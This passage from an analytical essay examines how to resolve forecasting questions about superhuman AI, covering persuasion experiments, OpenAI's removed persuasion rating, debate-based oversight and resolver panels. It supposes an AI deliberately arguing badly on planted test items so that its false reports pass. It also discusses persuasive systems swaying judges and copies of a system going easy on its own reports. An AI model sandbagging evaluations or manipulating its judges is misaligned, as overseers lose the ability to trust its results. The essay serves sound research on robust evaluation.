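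A couple of hundred traders joined in. They threatened the market's creator with bad ratings, offered him play money and sent him pictures of cats, none of which worked. One trader wrote to him every day, alternating between harsh and friendly messages, then met him in person and explained that he had a bet with his own son about the result. Others pledged money to charity. The creator had said that $10,000 in donations would persuade him, but he gave in during the last hours with about $4,000 pledged. He resolved the market yes, partly because of the family bet. He estimated that the donors might have given about half of the money anyway.

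He concluded that survey experiments miss what matters about persuasion. He thought that persuasion is slow and that one side's efforts provoke the other to push back, so other people will answer an AI's mildly persuasive political messages with their own. He also thought that out-persuading bored students in a chat window doesn't make an AI superhuman, just as beating random people at chess wouldn't. A better test is whether it can get someone to do what they have firmly decided not to do. He was confident that AI systems of the time could not do this.

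Commenters argued that if a few thousand dollars can buy the result, the test measures money more than persuasion. Another person in his position might have refused and drawn the opposite lesson. One commenter said that pressure doesn't always provoke resistance, since people urging someone to drink often encourage others to join in. The market also couldn't show that AI lacked superhuman persuasion, because no AI had competed.

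The commenters seem right that one case can establish little, since one success in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%. The market's creator was also both the person being persuaded and the person resolving the question, which makes the question circular. Traders who held yes shares had a reason to persuade him, so the price was partly a forecast of their own efforts. The case wasn't a clean human baseline either, because some of the daily messages looked as if an AI had written them.

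But the creator did identify something that the later experiments leave out. Hackenburg and colleagues answered his complaint about bored students by recruiting well-paid experts. They didn't test people determined to resist, or give a persuader a month to work on one person. The people being persuaded also had little to lose by changing their answers.

A question based on his idea would need a rule about money. The creator doubted that an AI deserves the credit when a person hands it $10,000 for bribes. He suggested comparing persuasion per dollar, and said that if an AI had got the same result with $30 of computing and a cheap present, he would have counted that as moderate evidence of superhuman skill. Allowing only words would be simpler, but it would exclude some of the methods that worked on him.

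### OpenAI's persuasion rating

Another way to avoid judging persuasion is to ask what a company reports about its own models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a set of rules for dangerous capabilities, included a four-level scale for persuasion.

| Level | What the model's content can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human writing, or a conversation with a random person |
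| High | Persuade about as well as someone who can change opinion across a whole country |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI described the critical level on its persuasion scale as a "superhuman persuasive threat". The scale has nothing between a random person and a figure of national influence, so beating championship debaters would not have settled whether a model was medium or high.

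OpenAI also used a second, much easier definition of "superhuman". According to the newsletter AI News, it treated a model as superhuman on one persuasion test if the model ranked at or above the 95th percentile of human responses. Morris and colleagues would call that "expert", since their "superhuman" level requires beating everyone. If forty people chosen at random each wrote a response, there would be an 87% chance at least one would beat a model at the 95th percentile.

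Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) asked whether, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would report a model that scored high or above on the four-level scale for persuasion "pre-mitigation" (before any safety measures). The question opened in December 2024, when OpenAI's latest rating was medium. Early forecasts from about ten people were between 40% and 52%. A survey on AI progress asked its 421 respondents the same question, and their median forecast was 40%.

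Anyone could read the reports used to settle this forecast, but OpenAI wrote them about its own models. Under the 2023 rules, it could not release a model that still scored high after safety measures. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to avoid that rating, and it could also change the scale.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework on 15 April 2025. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion is also absent from the separate list of categories for further research. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations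 of misuse.

Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out this removal. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi wrote that a capability matching the old critical level was obviously dangerous enough to track. He also asked OpenAI's o3 model and got a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research category. OpenAI's criteria are a defensible way to choose what to prepare for, since influence on public opinion is usually gradual and hard to trace to one model. But the removal left forecasters without the only body whose rating could settle their question.

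The survey's organisers, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), announced in May in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the persuasion question would resolve as ambiguous. Two similar questions, on cybersecurity and on models acting autonomously, had already resolved yes because OpenAI had reported the higher scores before it changed the framework. The organisers expected a question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to be ambiguous too, because OpenAI now measured that risk differently. But that question resolved yes in the final results, which the research organisation Epoch AI helped to analyse, because the organisers had found a way to match the newer models to the old threshold. They gave no result for persuasion because there was no longer any rating to match.

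Answers other than "ambiguous" were also reasonable. The question was whether OpenAI would report a high score by the deadline, and OpenAI never did, so a literal reader would say no. Another reader could argue for annulling the question because it didn't cover the possibility that OpenAI would drop the category.

Even a clear "no" would have provided almost no information about persuasion. By the end of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had begun collecting the conversations in which AI beat championship debaters. OpenAI was silent because of a decision about what to track.

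It would be safer to copy the definition and the test into a new question than to tie the question to OpenAI's documents, so that it can still be settled if the company drops them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now has a risk tier for "harmful manipulation", but that tier covers a kind of harm, and persuading people to give to Save the Children takes skill without being harmful. The company may also revise its documents again. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

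### Persuading almost anyone of anything

People who worry about superhuman persuasion often mean something like OpenAI's critical level, a system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Outperforming human experts is a much lower standard. If the best human can persuade 10% of people to do something and an AI can persuade 15%, the AI is superhuman by that lower standard, even though 85% of people still refuse.

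The average effect in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues doesn't show how many people changed sides. A rise of 13.9 points could mean that everyone moved by about 14 points, so that someone who started at 30 out of 100 ended at 44 and still opposed the proposal. It could also mean that about 14% of people moved from 0 to 100 and nobody else moved. The truth is presumably in between, and neither extreme is close to persuading almost everyone.

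The donation experiment is closer to the stronger claim, because people gave up real money. But they could lose at most £1, and many people are glad to give to a children's charity, so donating hardly counts as acting against their natural interest.

Organisers could test the stronger claim more directly by combining the two approaches. They would recruit a large number of people, offer each one £50 to refuse a particular harmless request, and randomly assign them to an AI, a human expert or a control conversation. They would then measure the share in each group who gave in and lost the money. If "almost anyone" means more than 95% of people, 59 people in the AI group would be enough to establish the claim with 95% confidence, provided they all gave in. If one refused, the test would need 93. It would still need the human experts for comparison, because getting people to agree to something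 they would nearly all do for a polite stranger would not show that the AI had superhuman skill.

The sample would have to include people who are hard to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the people being persuaded had chosen to take part, and that people who avoid such conversations may react differently. A system that persuades 95% of volunteers might fail with most of the people who would cut the conversation short.

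No ethical experiment could reach the stakes that OpenAI had in mind, such as getting officials to reveal secrets. Researchers could raise the reward for refusing from £1 to £10 and then £100, and compare how quickly the AI's success and the humans' success fall. That could settle a question about persuasion at £100 stakes, but forecasters would have to extrapolate a long way to reach state secrets.

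## Running a panel whose members might be persuaded

Organisers can't measure most skills by counting how many people change their minds, so they need a panel to judge the work itself. They can control what the judges see and when the judges vote, though they can't make them immune to persuasion.

Suppose a forecasting question asks whether an AI system is superhuman at finding errors in scientific papers. To qualify, the system must match the best human team on both the number of deliberately inserted errors it finds and the share of its other error reports that are genuine. A hidden answer key settles the first measure, but for the second, judges have to read each report and decide whether the paper really contains the error.

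The organisers could proceed in six steps:

1. The judges assess each report without the argument for it.
2. The organisers hide who wrote it.
3. They fix the length, speed and format of any argument the judges read later.
4. Someone argues the other side.
5. The organisers mix in planted items, whose correct answers they know and the judges don't.
6. The judges vote before discussing the reports, and again after a delay.

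### What the judges see

At first, a judge gets only the paper, the disputed sentence and a one-line claim, such as "this statistical test uses the wrong sample size." The judge checks the claim and records a verdict before reading any argument. Cai and colleagues found that arguments made AI graders accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones, and people have the same weakness.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about Covid, first alone and then after questioning an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. The adviser was right about half the time. When judges began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer in only 49.3% of sessions. Across all sessions, judges ended up agreeing with the adviser 84% of the time when it was right and 63%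 of the time when it was wrong.

Some errors are hard to see without an explanation, so a panel that never reads the argument will reject some correct reports, which lowers s, the true acceptance rate. In the same experiment, an adviser that was right corrected judges who had started out wrong in 74.7% of sessions. If judges vote both before and after reading the argument, the organisers can see how many verdicts it changed and, on planted items, whether the changes were improvements.

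The organisers hide who wrote each report because judges who particularly trust or distrust AI may hold its reports to a different standard. Labelling the AI's reports would probably not protect the judges, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found AI labels did not make messages less persuasive. Writing style may still reveal the author. An editor can put every report into the same template, but this takes time and may weaken a good report or improve a bad one. After the vote, the organisers can ask the judges to guess who wrote each report. If 60 out of 100 guesses are right, luck is an unlikely explanation and the disguise has partly failed.

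Some direct evidence supports limits on length and speed, since AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at their length and pace. A word limit may not be enough, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion depended more on the number of factual claims than on the number of words. The organisers could allow each argument 150 words and three claims. Some real errors take longer to explain, so a judge should be able to ask for more in writing. The limit applies to what the judges read, and the system can still spend as long on the paper as the question allows.

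### An advocate for the other side

Judges who hear one side may not think of the best objection to it. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their judges. Two advocates argue for opposite answers before a judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. In the example, one advocate would argue that the reported error is real, and the other that the paper is correct.

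Early experiments with debate had mixed results. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested it on questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debate helped the judges, and it helped more when the researchers selected for persuasive debaters. Kenton and colleagues (2024) included tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge had the same information as the debaters. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered without help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of the early gains came from debaters revealing hidden evidence, not from judges checking answers better. A panel that can read the scientific paper is closer to the judges in Kenton's tasks, who had the same information as the debaters.

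Two later studies compared debate with a lone adviser, using human judges. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the AI debaters could cite reference sources and the judges could question the debaters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each of their participants judged only one case. Every question in both studies had two possible answers.

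| Study | Help the judges received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two opposing debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two opposing debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gain in the study by Rahman and colleagues is useful. If the judges' mistakes after a debate fell evenly on true and false claims, 70.1% accuracy means an s of about 0.70 and an f (false acceptance rate) of about 0.30. For a claim with a 30% chance of being true, a judge's yes would then raise that chance to 50%. After a lone adviser, where s was 0.84 and f was 0.63, a yes would raise it only to 36%. Judges accepted more true claims after a lone adviser than after a debate, but also many more false ones.

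The larger gain that Carro and colleagues found is less impressive than it looks. Accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also began ten points below the group with a lone adviser, although the researchers had balanced the two groups' general beliefs. If that low start was partly bad luck, some members would have improved simply by guessing again.

### Style, order and weak critics

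Style still affects verdicts even when judges hear from an opponent. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI debaters accuse different suspects in four detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by making them longer or adding jargon or logical fallacies. The 369 judges earned a bonus for identifying the culprit. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), and only 30% of judges could identify that side afterwards.

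Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical rewrite might have less effect. But a developer who trains a system to win debates would also select for arguments that persuade judges.

Judges whose written reasons focused on physical evidence named the culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Looking for such evidence may have made them more accurate, or better judges may look for it more often. Still, requiring every judge to identify the passage or calculation that decided the verdict takes little effort.

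Speaking order may matter too. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story used only one order, so the comparison is between two different pairs of stories, and the pair with the lower score may just have been harder. Carro and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the second speaker has an advantage. If the organisers show each order to half of the judges, they don't need to predict which speaker the order will favour.

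The opponent also has to be good enough. Elasky and colleagues tested AI judges on code and logic problems whose answers a program could check. One model proposed an answer, and another, the critic, wrote an argument for or against it. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic reduced f by 7.3 to 10.0 points, with little change in how often judges rejected correct answers. In the other two, the critic made no clear difference.

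In the combinations that failed, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judge also checked answers less often when there was a critic, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five combinations, but organisers can still test whether the critic beats the judges on planted items before the real judging, and require the judges to check each objection themselves.

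It may be hard to find a critic who can match a superhuman system. Scientists have a strong reason to dispute an error the system reports in their paper, but they may not understand the error or may defend a real mistake. A second copy of the system would be capable enough, but if the system benefits from a yes verdict, the copy may challenge its reports only weakly. An AI from another company would have less reason to hold back.

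The advisers could instead cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a procedure in which two AI advisers work through their disagreements step by step. The weakest AI judges scored 6.3% higher with it than with debate, while stronger ones scored about 3% lower. Cooperation also removes some protection against mistakes the advisers share, because neither has a reason to look for them.

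Debate gives judges more to read, but a single critique may be enough, since Elasky and colleagues found that later rebuttals made no measurable difference. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that for precisely defined yes-or-no problems, a judge can reach the right answer by inspecting very little of a debate's transcript.

### Arguments too long to check

A critic may know that a conclusion is wrong without being able to find the mistake in the argument for it. Researchers call this the obfuscated-argument problem.

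Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes, the smaller of which is below the number's square root. The debater picks a number X and splits the claim into two parts: the number has no prime factor below X, and it has none between X and the square root. The opponent can reply that one part must be false, but can't reliably say which. An opponent who could do that could find the smaller prime by halving the range about a thousand times, and nobody has a practical method for factoring such numbers on an ordinary computer.

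In this case a quick standard test shows that the number is not prime, so the judge doesn't need the factor, but most subjects have no such test. As with the hundred-claim strategic memo, a judge who checks a few steps at random will probably miss the only false one, so the argument will look almost the same as a sound one of equal length. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that the problem had already emerged naturally in experiments Barnes described in 2020.

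One remedy is to make debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a human can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be impossibly long, even when an AI could follow a short version. A system may recognise a faulty research design almost at once but need thousands of pages to justify that judgment step by step to a layperson.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that the critic estimate probabilities instead of finding the flaw. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and the critic, now called the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. To win, the prover must pick one of these probabilities and show that it is too high or too low. If neither side can find the flaw, the estimator wins, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by hiding a flaw so well that even the prover can't find it.

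The drawback is that the estimator can also defeat some correct arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their parts. The method can accept a correct argument only if small changes in those probabilities would not overturn the conclusion, a condition called stability. Three of the researchers later found and fixed a mistake in how an earlier version of the proof defined stability.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, offer a simpler method for the same kind of problem. Suppose everyone agrees to accept a statistical assumption if most of the sound published papers in a field support it. Alice says that two thirds do, when no more than half do. She must then have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of the ones she counts as support. If her opponent, Bob, picks one of the papers she counts as support at random,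 he has at least a 25% chance of catching her. With ten independent picks, the chance is at least 94%.

If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one false entry is enough to make her wrong. A random sample of ten of her 50 papers would include the false one only 20% of the time. Under the rules Li and colleagues propose, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to single errors, and she loses.

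The method can be repeated when the smaller claims are themselves complicated. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of choosing a false claim at each of three levels, he has a 1/64 chance of reaching a false claim simple enough for a human to check. About 190 attempts give him a 95% chance of doing so at least once. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean examining 99³, or about 970,000, claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

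These results help least when every step of an argument is essential. In a mathematical proof with a hundred steps, one false step ruins the whole argument. A proof checker is the better tool for such arguments. The theory also assumes that humans judge the smallest claims correctly. If the system can persuade a judge that a paper supports the assumption when it doesn't, Bob can lose even after choosing the right paper.

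### Planting reports with known answers

The organisers can't eliminate persuasion, so they need to measure how much remains. In the example, they plant errors in the papers to see how many the system and the human team find. They also plant true and false error reports among those the judges assess, to measure s and f.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) shows how to do the first part. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. His first set of errors had been too easy to show which systems were better.

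Litvak did not measure how many of the systems' other comments were correct. The system that found 71 planted errors made 512 comments in total, and some of the other 440 or so may have identified real flaws in the original papers. A system could raise its score by flagging everything suspicious, so the invented question also counts false reports.

Planted errors need checking as well. For *FLAWS* (2025), a similar test, reviewers examined errors that two AI models had inserted into 59 papers. They judged 53 of one model's errors and 57 of the other's to be real. If a tenth of the planted errors aren't real, perfect judges will uphold only 90% of the reports about them, and the organisers will wrongly conclude that s is 0.90.

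To measure s, the organisers can use the system's and the team's reports of planted errors as the true reports. To measure f, they need false reports that are as persuasive as the real ones. They could choose passages they have verified, for example by recalculating the results from the original data, and have both the system and the team write reports claiming an error there. But a competitor may argue better or worse for a claim it knows to be false than for one it believes. False reports that it produces unprompted about verified passages are better evidence, though there may be too few of them.

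The rates should be measured separately for each competitor, because a pooled f would hide differences in how persuasive their false reports are. With 100 planted false reports and an f near 0.50, the 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60.

### Voting, waiting and voting again

Each judge votes privately before the panel discusses anything. If three judges are each right 57.6% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right about 61% of the time. Discussion can remove that independence if a judge persuaded by the system convinces the others.

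Carro and colleagues compared combining individual judgments with group discussion. When they combined individual judgments into majority votes, debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. In a separate condition, groups of two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes after voting, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Experts who discuss technical evidence for several days might learn more from each other.

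Requiring a panel to agree may make it less accurate. In panels of three copies of the same AI model, requiring consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. But discussion helped panels of seven judges based on different models, so its value depends partly on who the members are.

The judges' confidence is also worth recording. Of the human judges who had read a debate, 61.3% were right, compared with 75.0% of those who were at least 85% confident. But only 27.6% of the judges were that confident, so a panel that counted only confident votes would leave many reports undecided. A lone persuasive adviser can also make people confident in a wrong answer, as Rahman and colleagues observed in judges with mainstream views on Covid.

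Judges vote a second time after a delay because persuasion fades, as it did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. If many judges then withdraw their support for a report, the argument may have convinced them more than the evidence did.

None of these studies tested whether a delay improves verdicts. Judges may forget good reasons along with bad ones, or repeat their first vote to appear consistent. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions only at the start, right after the conversation and months later, so their results don't show whether two weeks would be enough. At the second vote, the judges should see the paper and the one-line claim again, but not the arguments. The criteria must specify in advance which vote counts, or the losing side will argue for the other one.

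### Does the AI match the human team?

In the invented example, the AI finds 62 of the 100 planted errors and the best human team finds 45, so the AI passes the first part of the test. The judges uphold 80% of the AI's other reports and 75% of the team's. Without planted reports, the organisers would conclude that the AI had passed the second part too and resolve the question yes.

The planted reports show that s is 0.95 for both competitors. However, the judges accept 50% of the AI's false reports and only 15% of the team's. The correction from the earlier model then gives the share of reports that are really genuine:

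AI: (0.80 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50) = 67%

Human team: (0.75 − 0.15)/(0.95 − 0.15) = 75%

The verdict changes from yes to no. The AI's reports looked better because the judges had more trouble rejecting its false ones. How far the AI falls short depends on its f.

| False acceptance rate for the AI's reports | Share of its reports that are genuine | At least the team's 75%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 81% | Yes |
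| 0.35 | 75% | Yes, exactly |
| 0.40 | 73% | No |
| 0.50 | 67% | No |
| 0.60 | 57% | No |

The AI falls short at every value from 0.40 to 0.60, but the other figures are uncertain too. Suppose the judges assessed 400 of the AI's other reports and 200 of the team's, and the organisers planted 100 false reports from each competitor. They measured s on the 62 and 45 reports of planted errors. The gap of 8 points between the corrected shares then has a standard error of about 9 points. If the AI and the team were equal, a gap at least this large in the team's favour would appear about 17% of the time.

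The criteria must therefore specify who bears the burden of proof. The question resolves no if the AI must show that it matches the team, but yes if a no requires clear evidence that the AI is worse. With four times as many reports of every kind, the same gap would still be slightly less than two standard errors.

Assessing more reports would take a lot of expert time. The panel already has about 900 to assess, including the planted ones. If three judges each spend 20 minutes on every report, that is 900 hours before any second vote.

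With a different question, the AI could come out ahead on the same figures. About 267 of its 400 other reports identified genuine errors, compared with 150 of the team's 200. A journal with enough staff to check every report might prefer the AI, while an editor who has to rely on each report would prefer the team.

### Where the truth is unknown

The organisers measured f only on passages they could verify. Those passages probably contain more arithmetic and fewer hard questions about research design than the rest of the papers. Litvak likewise warns that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones scientists make. On a subtle question, the AI may argue better and the judges may have less to check, so f could be well above 0.50.

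The organisers can look for a trend by grouping the planted reports by difficulty. Suppose f is 0.30 on easy ones and 0.50 on harder ones. If f reaches 0.70 on questions nobody can verify, and most of the AI's other reports are on such questions, only about 40% of its reports are genuine. The 0.70 is an extrapolation, and f might instead level off or rise faster.

The AI might also recognise when the organisers had planted a false report for it to defend, and argue badly on purpose. If this lowered the measured f to 0.15 while the real f stayed at 0.50, the correction would put the AI's share of genuine reports at 81%, and the question would wrongly resolve yes.

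A partial check is to choose 30 of the AI's upheld reports at random after the vote and investigate each for several weeks, perhaps by obtaining the original data or repeating the analysis. The AI can't know in advance which reports the organisers will choose. If f is 0.50, about 24 of the 30 should prove genuine. If only 15 do, f was probably closer to 0.70 and the planted reports were misleading. This check also covers only errors that someone can eventually confirm, and the investigators must not rely on the AI's own explanation when they do so.

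## Who gives the verdict, and what happens in a dispute

Most forecasting questions could not justify the cost of a panel that spends 900 hours on error reports, so questions in use mostly rely on cheaper resolvers. These resolvers differ in how much they know, what they stand to gain, how easily the system under test could influence them, and what a forecaster can do if they disagree with the verdict.

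| Resolver | Knowledge of the skill | Stake in the verdict | Exposure to persuasion | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question's author | Varies widely | May have bet or argued publicly | High, since everyone knows whom to lobby | Usually only a plea to the same person |
| Platform staff | General, rarely expert | The platform needs traders' trust | Moderate | A review, often at the platform's discretion |
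| Standing expert council | High | Low if members have no ties to developers | Moderate, since members are known years ahead | Other members can hear the case again |
| One-off panel | High if well chosen | Depends on who picks and pays it | Lower if the names stay secret until the vote | None unless the criteria provide one |
| Token holders | Usually little | May have bet on the result | High, since they argue in public | Their vote is usually the last stage |
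| The developer | Highest | Very large | High, since its staff use the system daily | None unless a contract provides one |
| AI model fixed in advance | Broad, but out of date by the deadline | No money at stake | High if it reads the system's arguments | Running it again changes little |

The people who know a system best often work for its developer, so it is hard to find a resolver who is both well informed and independent. Letting the question's author resolve it alone is cheap and leaves room for common sense, but traders on Manifold have already talked one author out of his promise to resolve a question "no".

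### Platform staff and token holders

On Kalshi, a staff member decides whether events have met the criteria, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains. Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based prediction market, relies on votes by holders of a token called UMA. They stake tokens on an answer, and losing voters forfeit theirs to the winners.

Each voter therefore has a reason to choose the answer that most others will choose. This is usually the true answer, because it is the obvious one to settle on. Token holders also want people to keep trusting the system, since otherwise their tokens lose value. But a voter who is 70% sure that an AI system is not superhuman, and 80% sure that most other voters will say it is, can expect to earn more by voting yes. When few voters can check a claim, a persuasive argument that everyone has read may decide the vote even among people it did not persuade.

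Astral Codex Ten describes only one recent dispute as a real breakdown of this system, and it wasn't about AI. In March 2025, traders who would profit from a yes called for a vote on whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States. They chose a time when Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting. With two minutes left in the vote, an employee announced that the answer should be no. Voters had no time to react, so Polymarket switched its recommendation to yes, and yes won with 99% of the vote.

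Staff can also reach a verdict that follows the rules but is factually wrong. Kalshi settled a market on the size of the 2025 Oscars audience using the first figures published in the *New York Times*. The paper published higher figures the next day, but Kalshi kept its verdict because the criteria required only a figure from a major news source.

Such cases are rare. Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand, and Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the disputes to honest disagreement over ambiguous rules. But nearly all of these markets concern events that reporters can see, such as elections and sport, so a good record on them is weak evidence that the same staff or token holders could recognise superhuman strategic advice.

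### A council of experts

In 2019 a project called Parallel Forecast tried to provide better-informed resolvers for questions about AI. It recruited researchers with technical expertise who would volunteer their judgment to any forecasting project that asked. It called them the AI Forecasting Resolution Council and wanted them to handle four kinds of question:

- whether someone could have built a system, such as a self-taught Othello program, even though nobody tried
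- how results on one benchmark compare with results on another, after researchers have moved from the first to the second
- what a term means in practice, such as how much built-in knowledge a program may have and still count as self-taught
- how plausible a research programme will seem to a particular evaluator in three years' time

In the last kind of question, forecasters are predicting the evaluator's opinion. The founders saw that forecasters might then study the evaluator instead of the research. They wanted to choose evaluators whose quirks would be harder to predict than the research, so that studying the research would be a better use of forecasters' time.

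The founders set no limit on the number of judges, because they could draw some at random for each verdict. Random selection protects well against someone who targets a few judges. If a developer has persuaded 5 of 100 judges, a random panel of three has only a 0.6% chance of including at least two of them. Random selection protects much less against a system that everyone uses. If 40 of the 100 judges have adopted the system's view of its own abilities, that chance rises to 35%.

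The council does not seem to have lasted. In 2023, forecasters wrote a long list of AI questions for the funder Open Philanthropy. They worded many of them to resolve according to a "resolution council's" best estimate, but noted that this would help only if such a council existed and was willing to do the work. Some of the questions have deadlines as late as 2050. Volunteers may enjoy settling one interesting case, but a question that resolves decades from now needs an institution that will still exist then and can pay the judges.

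The Forecasting Research Institute has used a panel differently, counting AGI as having arrived once a majority of panelists agree that it exists. This is easy to settle because the organisers only have to count answers. But the date then depends on when the median panelist becomes convinced. If good evidence has convinced 45% of the panel, and a persuasive system wins over another 6%, the question resolves yes without any change in the technology. Panelists who also forecast such a question are partly predicting their own votes.

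### The AGI clause

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the companies' public accounts of this condition changed after Microsoft's investment in 2019.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That may be good enough for a mission statement, but a contract would also have to specify which humans the systems must outperform, how to measure "most" of the work, and who decides.

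In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test for AGI in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Profits are much harder to fake with a good argument than intelligence is. But a company could earn $100 billion from a popular product that is far from AGI, and a system that could do almost any job might earn much less if competitors offered the same thing cheaply. The reported test also required only the ability to generate the profits, not that they had already been earned, so the companies could still have disagreed about a forecast of future earnings.

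In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added a panel of independent experts, who would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that there was no clear definition, no stated criteria and no indication of who would serve. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to claim an AGI milestone.

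The panel could have stopped a false declaration by OpenAI, but the announced process began only once OpenAI had made a declaration. Microsoft would lose rights after a declaration, so OpenAI had a reason to declare early and Microsoft had a reason to want a delay. Opposed interests can produce a fair panel if both sides must accept its members, as is often the case with arbitrators. Outsiders couldn't tell whether this panel would be chosen that way.

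Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. This part of the agreement was well designed because it limited how much either company could lose if the panel never reached a verdict.

In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. The companies had apparently found it easier to agree on dates than on how to recognise AGI. Willison and the news site The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

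### Two ways to mark the same exam

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had solved the first five problems, for 35 points out of 42. The two companies used different graders.

OpenAI ran its own evaluation, in which three former Olympiad medallists graded each proof independently and then had to agree on a score (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google DeepMind's proofs went to the Olympiad's own coordinators, who certified the result (Willison, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

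vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, describes the official process from the inside, having coordinated the marking of Problem 3 that year. The coordinators first try the problem themselves. Before they see any student's work, they write a marking scheme that sets out what each kind of partial progress is worth. The leader of each national team then makes the best honest case for that team's students, while the coordinators try to treat every country alike. If they can't agree, the case can go to a final meeting of the jury. So the official process has fixed criteria, an advocate and a route of appeal.

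Strict marking could have reduced either system's medal from gold to silver, because both scored 35 points, exactly the minimum for gold in 2025. The official scheme for Problem 3 was so harsh that vEnhance several times called over a senior colleague to assure team leaders that it really was that strict. If official coordinators had a 5% chance of taking a point off each of OpenAI's five proofs, OpenAI would have had a 77% chance of keeping its gold.

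I don't think this is a strong reason to doubt OpenAI's score, because the company published the proofs and any competent mathematician could check them for gaps. Publication partly made up for the lack of an official verdict. Publishing strategic advice would help much less, because outside readers would face the same difficulty as the original judges.

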